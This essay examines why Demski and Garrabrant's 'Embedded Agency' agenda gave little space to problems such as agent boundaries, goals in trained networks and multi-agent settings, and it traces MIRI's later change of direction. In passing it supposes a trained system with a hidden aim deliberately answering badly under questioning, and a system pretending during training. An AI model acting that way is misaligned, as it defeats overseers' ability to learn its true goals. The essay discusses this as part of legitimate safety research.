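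This matters for Emmy because she sees only part of her world. All these theorems assume the dualistic picture of an agent. If Emmy were nearly optimal for every long goal, her choices would determine an accurate model of her whole environment. She is too small to contain such a model, so she cannot be that competent unless her world is regular enough to have a short description. At most, we can use the theorems to infer what she must know about the parts of the world where she is competent.

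### What the theorems leave open

Cyberneticians had long claimed something similar. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But the "model" in their theorem is just the controller's rule for responding to each state, which can be to do the same thing in every state. Richens and colleagues prove more, because the model they recover predicts what the environment will do.

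However, they show only that the information is in the agent's policy. They say explicitly that the theorem does not establish how an agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it. We could extract the same probabilities from a table that listed a good response to every situation and goal. The theorem therefore does not predict the belief states or planned routes that other researchers have found inside networks. It also does not show that an agent divides the world as we do, because whoever asks the questions supplies the states used to write the model.

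We can learn even less from the theorem about what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives the model from a policy and a known goal. It assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal we give it, but an engineer worried about an inner optimizer cannot take that for granted. If a system with another aim deliberately chose badly when questioned, the method would still return a model, but the model could be wrong.

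## Why did these problems have no clear place in the list?

An engineer who questions a trained system wants to know what it is trying to achieve, while Emmy's questions are mostly about herself, such as how to weigh an action she will not take or how far to trust her later judgement. This difference may be one reason Demski and Garrabrant gave the five later problems so little space.

There are three other candidates. Demski and Garrabrant took a single agent as their unit, they inherited most of their topics from an agenda older than large language models, and they chose what confused them, not what engineers could use. None of the four explanations accounts for all five gaps:

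| Problem | Questions from inside | One agent as the unit | An older agenda | Choice by confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Goals in trained systems | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Shared abstractions | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Several agents | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Structure inside networks | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

### Emmy's side and the engineer's side

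Demski and Garrabrant argue against looking at decision problems from outside. An outsider who tries out different agents in the five-and-ten problem already treats the world as a function of what the agent does, and Emmy, the embedded agent, cannot observe that function. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined the intelligence of an embedded agent by imagining a superintelligent designer who surveys reality and picks an agent to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that an embedded agent has to work out how to reason while it is inside the world.

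This is a good reason not to build Emmy's decision theory from outside, but it doesn't rule out asking other questions from outside. An engineer does stand outside a trained network, so she can swap one set of weights for another, run both in the same maze and compare the results. She still has to decide which variables to treat as the agent.

An example in the revised text shows what is missed when only Emmy's side is considered. An agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is a superb judge of character or can read the agent's source code, wants to know whether it would steal. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that the results of stealing once, as an unpredictable experiment, are a poor guide to the results of being an agent that steals. They take the interviewer's skill for granted. But the interviewer has to find out what the applicant's goals are, perhaps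 by finding structure in its code, and both of these tasks are among the five problems.

The inside view therefore explains fairly well why the list says little about goals and networks. It works less well for boundaries, because Emmy Model 1 faces that problem from inside when she has to decide whether the other robot's choice is also hers. Problems between agents are a mixed case. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face their problem from inside, but it takes someone looking at both firms to ask whether two faithful AI systems will leave their owners worse off. Shared abstractions are also a mixed case, because a successor faces part of the problem from inside when it has to find its maker's concepts in its own model of the world.

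A further difficulty is that Emmy sometimes has to do the engineer's job. If she accidentally creates an optimizer while searching for a solution, she needs to find out whether it has an aim of its own, even though it is part of her. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how a system that is supposed to learn what humans want could reliably identify humans in the world, and they warn that decent object recognition might not be enough. So they had come across outside questions, and the inside view doesn't explain why they didn't pursue them further.

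### One agent that should stay in one piece

Demski and Garrabrant describe subsystem alignment as the problem of being "one unified agent". An agent that builds houses may need a part that plans stairs, but that part should care about stairs only as parts of houses. They also want an agent to be unified over time. They take the standard argument for Bayesian updating to show that if an agent learns in any other way, its actions on Monday will conflict at least slightly with its actions on Tuesday. Embedded agents cannot do Bayesian updating, so they are liable to get into "wars with their future selves".

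Even robust delegation, which explicitly involves two agents, is really about one. In a comment on the robust delegation post, one of its two authors conceded that choosing a successor seems "a bit of a stretch" as a fundamental part of agency, and preferred to think of an agent that must keep optimising stably over time.

Someone who starts from one agent and asks how to hold it together will tend to see other agents as parts of the environment or as parts of the first agent that work against it. This tendency explains why the list has no heading for groups whose members want different things and are entitled to. It also explains why Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent's models with each other but not with another agent's models. It doesn't explain the gaps about goals and networks, because one can ask what goals a single network has, or what is inside it, without mentioning a second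 network. It partly explains the gap about boundaries. Even a lone agent has a boundary that somebody must find, but the question becomes more pressing when nobody knows how many agents there are. The method in *Discovering Agents* had this problem, because the number of agents it found could depend on how detailed the graph was.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest an assumption they find in decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right about the field, Demski and Garrabrant were following a custom common beyond MIRI. Timaite and Castelle's objection would also apply to most of the later tests for goals, because those tests consider one system at a time.

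### An agenda older than language models

The posts came out in the autumn of 2018, before OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of their topics were older. The list was described at MIRI as mostly the original agent foundations agenda plus subsystem alignment. MIRI had introduced the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish that agenda from its 2016 agenda on advanced machine learning systems, where questions about trained networks fit more naturally. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI also put its main effort into a separate set of research directions that involved much more engineering.

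This division of labour partly explains why the text has so little about the inside of networks. Demski and Garrabrant certainly had machine learning in mind, since they remark that it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the system itself. But in response to the danger of inner optimizers, they wonder whether one could solve problems by "figuring things out" instead of by massive search. They hoped to avoid depending on products that nobody understands, whereas people who study language models have to deal with ones that already exist.

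Newness is a weak explanation for the other problems. Dennett published *The Intentional Stance* in 1987, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in 1993, and Friston had been applying Markov blankets to living things for years. Orseau and two colleagues published their statistical test for agents in the same year as the list. Language models later made some of these questions easier to investigate, since a researcher can now give one goal to eight different models or let 200 agents settle on a name. That helps to explain the later interest in goals and groups, but not why theorists left the questions alone in 2018. Inheritance from the older agenda isn't a complete explanation either, because Demski and Garrabrant added subsystem alignment when they thought that agenda lacked something, and they could have added more.

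### Confusion as a guide

According to Demski and Garrabrant, both the old agenda and the new list came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation "seemed most conceptually confusing". This test could exclude problems that are hard without being mysterious. Game theorists understand why two firms in a prisoner's dilemma both lose, and the difficulty is building institutions that prevent it. Someone who wants to know what a particular network computes mainly needs to examine it. However, the other problems should have passed this test. What makes a moving grasshopper one thing, and what it means for a system to have a goal, are at least as puzzling as what would happen if one took the other banknote.

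Perhaps confusion depends too much on who is confused to be a good basis for a list. *We are confused about agency*, an essay about the use of that phrase to justify research agendas, considers whether "we" might refer to humanity, the agent foundations community or only the speaker. The essay suggests that the phrase often relies on something like the claim that the leading AI laboratories are confused and the speaker's own community is not. Two people who draw up a list from their own confusions will omit whatever doesn't puzzle them and file other puzzles under the one that bothers them most. The latter seems to have happened to boundaries, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as part of the puzzle about counterfactuals.

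In a 2018 essay, "Realism about rationality", the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested a deeper source of the disagreement over such topics. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in an equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biology makes no sense without fitness, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for it, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, think that intelligence is more like momentum. They find it natural to suppose, for instance, that an ideal decision theory exists or that an advanced AI will very likely be an agent. Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness, and gave this view as the source of his scepticism about agent foundations. In a 2020 note, he restated the issue as how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about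 the AI systems whose behaviour worries us.

If intelligence is like fitness, researchers should study particular minds closely, as biologists study organisms. Realists, who thought it was like momentum, would have had less reason to examine trained networks or test them for goals. But realism can't explain the other gaps, because the people who later filled them were often realists too. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about what a wide range of minds will find in the world, Critch wanted one definition to cover living systems from cells to nations, and singular learning theory goes further by offering a formula.

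One reader defended the realists with an analogy. Imagine some early astronomers who insist that the planets follow a simple rule and must therefore move in circles, while others say that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will find the right rule. Ngo answered that planetary motion is unusually easy to put into equations. He thought the same attitude would be a poor one for a sociologist studying what makes people happy, or for an investor trying to work out which start-ups succeed. Another reader, who reviewed the essay later, called it a straw man and doubted that giving up realism would much change how important MIRI's style of research seemed. Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the view he criticised, so his essay is better evidence of what divided people in 2018 than of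 what divides them today.

The argument about usefulness continues. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard even to think of relevant experiments, because the powerful agents the field concerns do not exist yet. Altair compares the work to computer science, where someone who has the idea of a computing machine can develop much of the theory without further data. An anonymous commenter replies that humans and current AI models already provide evidence. The commenter wants to know in which respects they are well described as agents, and thinks this may be the most important question the field could answer.

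Another commenter defended Altair by pointing out that many basic scientific concepts, including Turing machines and information theory, came from first-principles reasoning. The critic replied that such concepts lasted only because scientists later tested them. The critic's demand is close to the problem of detecting goals in trained systems. Choosing topics because they are confusing doesn't exclude that problem, but it gives theorists little reason to study it experimentally.

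### A blind spot or a way of sorting?

The lack of a heading for these problems may not need explaining, because Demski and Garrabrant never claimed that their list was complete. Ben Pace and other contributors to the Alignment Forum's wiki call embedded agency "not a fully formalized research agenda", and a MIRI colleague understood Garrabrant to see it as a cluster of related confusions.

Demski and Garrabrant also mention the later problems more often than the contents page shows. They list transparency under subsystem alignment, and they mention it again in a clause about high-level models, which says that world-models "should be made out of understandable parts". In their conclusion, they hope that a better theory will help future developers analyse the internal properties of their systems. Someone who wanted to work on networks could have found encouragement there.

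The headings may also reflect how people sort problems more than which problems they have noticed. One reader of the posts asked why ontological crises belong under embedded world-models, since a dualistic agent could have one too. Alexei, for example, might discover that his game contains no such thing as the treasure he was looking for. The same reasoning could justify leaving problems out. Two dualistic agents dividing ten units between them need a fallback as much as two embedded agents do, so there is no special reason to include bargaining in a list about embeddedness.

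Wentworth and Demski later disagreed about how to classify one such problem. Suppose we ask an AI system to predict what Dr Nefarious will do, and he knows that we will act on the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, he can manipulate us by choosing what to do, but a prediction that carries no information about him is useless. Many people would call this a problem of inner alignment, because there is a hostile agent inside the system's model. Wentworth classified it as outer alignment, the problem of specifying what we want, because nobody can say what we want the system to do here. Demski replied that a problem can belong to both categories.

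These arguments largely succeed for boundaries, because the 2018 text contains the question and moving a few paragraphs would have given it a heading. They succeed in part for abstraction, which has a subsection, though not one about different minds. They are much weaker for goals in trained systems, which the text covers only in one sentence on what counts as an optimizer. Rearranging the text would not turn that sentence, or the single word "transparency", into an account of the problem. The same is true of the list entries on coordination and extortion.

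### Would Wentworth's formula have done better?

In a forum comment, Wentworth summed up embedded agency as abstraction plus generality plus goal-directedness. He meant that an embedded agent is roughly a low-level system that abstracts into a goal-directed one, and that the goal-directed system works across many environments that call for different behaviour. In another discussion he pictured such an agent as an observer would, imagining the universe as an enormous circuit and drawing a box around one finite piece of it. That piece takes in information, calculates for a while and chooses an output that serves some objective.

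The clockwork mouse seems to want cheese only as long as the maze's rules stay the same, so it has some goal-directedness but very little generality.

Wentworth's three parts and the four subproblems would place the later problems as follows:

| Problem | Place in the 2018 list | Place in Wentworth's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Remarks under decision theory and world-models | None of its own, though someone has to draw the box |
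| Goals in trained systems | One sentence under subsystem alignment | Goal-directedness |
| Shared abstractions | A subsection, on one agent's models only | Abstraction |
| Several agents | Three undescribed list entries | None |
| Structure inside networks | The word "transparency" | Partly abstraction, as what the weights amount to at a higher level |

The formula handles goals and abstractions better, and suggests how the two are connected. Wentworth expects optimizers with many different goals to use abstraction, because their computing power is limited and most things in the universe affect only their neighbours. He also expects the abstractions they use to depend rather little on their goals. Human goals are about things such as cars and trees, not individual atoms, so we can hardly state them without a theory of abstraction.

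But the formula has no clearer place for groups of agents, and using it would have left other problems without a place. It specifies when an observer should call something an embedded agent, but not how the agent should act. Corrigibility and updateless decision theory have no obvious place in it.

Self-reference would not disappear either. In Wentworth's view, the physical world is one big network of causes and contains no self-reference. Self-reference arises when an agent compresses that world into a model small enough to fit in its head, because the model then has to include the agent and its model. Wentworth would handle this with a model that works like a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The agent would expand only the parts of the model it needed, and the interesting problem would be which questions about itself it could answer, and how fast. This is close to where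 Demski and Garrabrant began. If they had used Wentworth's three parts as headings, counterfactuals might have been the topic without a clear place.

### MIRI's change of direction

Demski and Garrabrant later revised the list more than once, and some of their 2020 changes concern the problems discussed here, such as a system that pretends during training. But they last changed the paper in October 2020, before Critch's series on boundaries, *Discovering Agents* or any of the experiments on language models appeared.

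MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance research in 2023. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote that the engineering-heavy programme of 2017 had "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, but MIRI did not try to enlarge it.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become a separate group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Demski (2024)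 wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. When he wrote this, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

MIRI said that it withdrew because time was short. Its announcement did not criticise the choice of problems, and MIRI praised the team for "stellar work". An employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. MIRI's withdrawal is therefore no evidence that the list had the wrong headings. It may help to explain why nobody added new ones, since the people who might have done so lost their institution just as language models were making questions about trained systems urgent.

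### In which communities are the five problems central?

In the community that grew up around MIRI, every later problem except the one about groups has become its own programme. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype*, a forum post, lists ten approaches to the foundations of intelligent systems. Critch's boundaries, Wentworth's natural abstractions, *Discovering Agents* and ambitious attempts to understand the inside of neural networks each have an entry alongside Embedded Agency. None of the ten is about groups of agents. This is one person's list, so it shows that people think of these as separate programmes, but not how many people work on each. The field's limits are also unclear. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* praises the mission of Dovetail, a group that wants to use mathematics to understand "the nature of AI agents",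 but observes that people have not settled what agent foundations is.

Outside that community, the problems differ greatly in importance. The inside of networks is a major research subject at large companies, including Anthropic, and researchers in universities and industry regularly test language models for goals. Cooperative AI has its own research community that studies groups of agents, and companies such as Microsoft simulate markets of agents. Publications show who works on a question, but not what share of the available money or attention it gets.

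Natural latents and Critch's version of boundaries remain specialties. By Shallow Review's estimate, very few people work on natural abstractions. Neuroscientists study Markov blankets, and machine learning researchers study whether networks converge on the same representations, but most of them do so for reasons unrelated to embedded agency. Only three of the five problems became central to AI research as a whole, and Demski and Garrabrant wrote least about those three.
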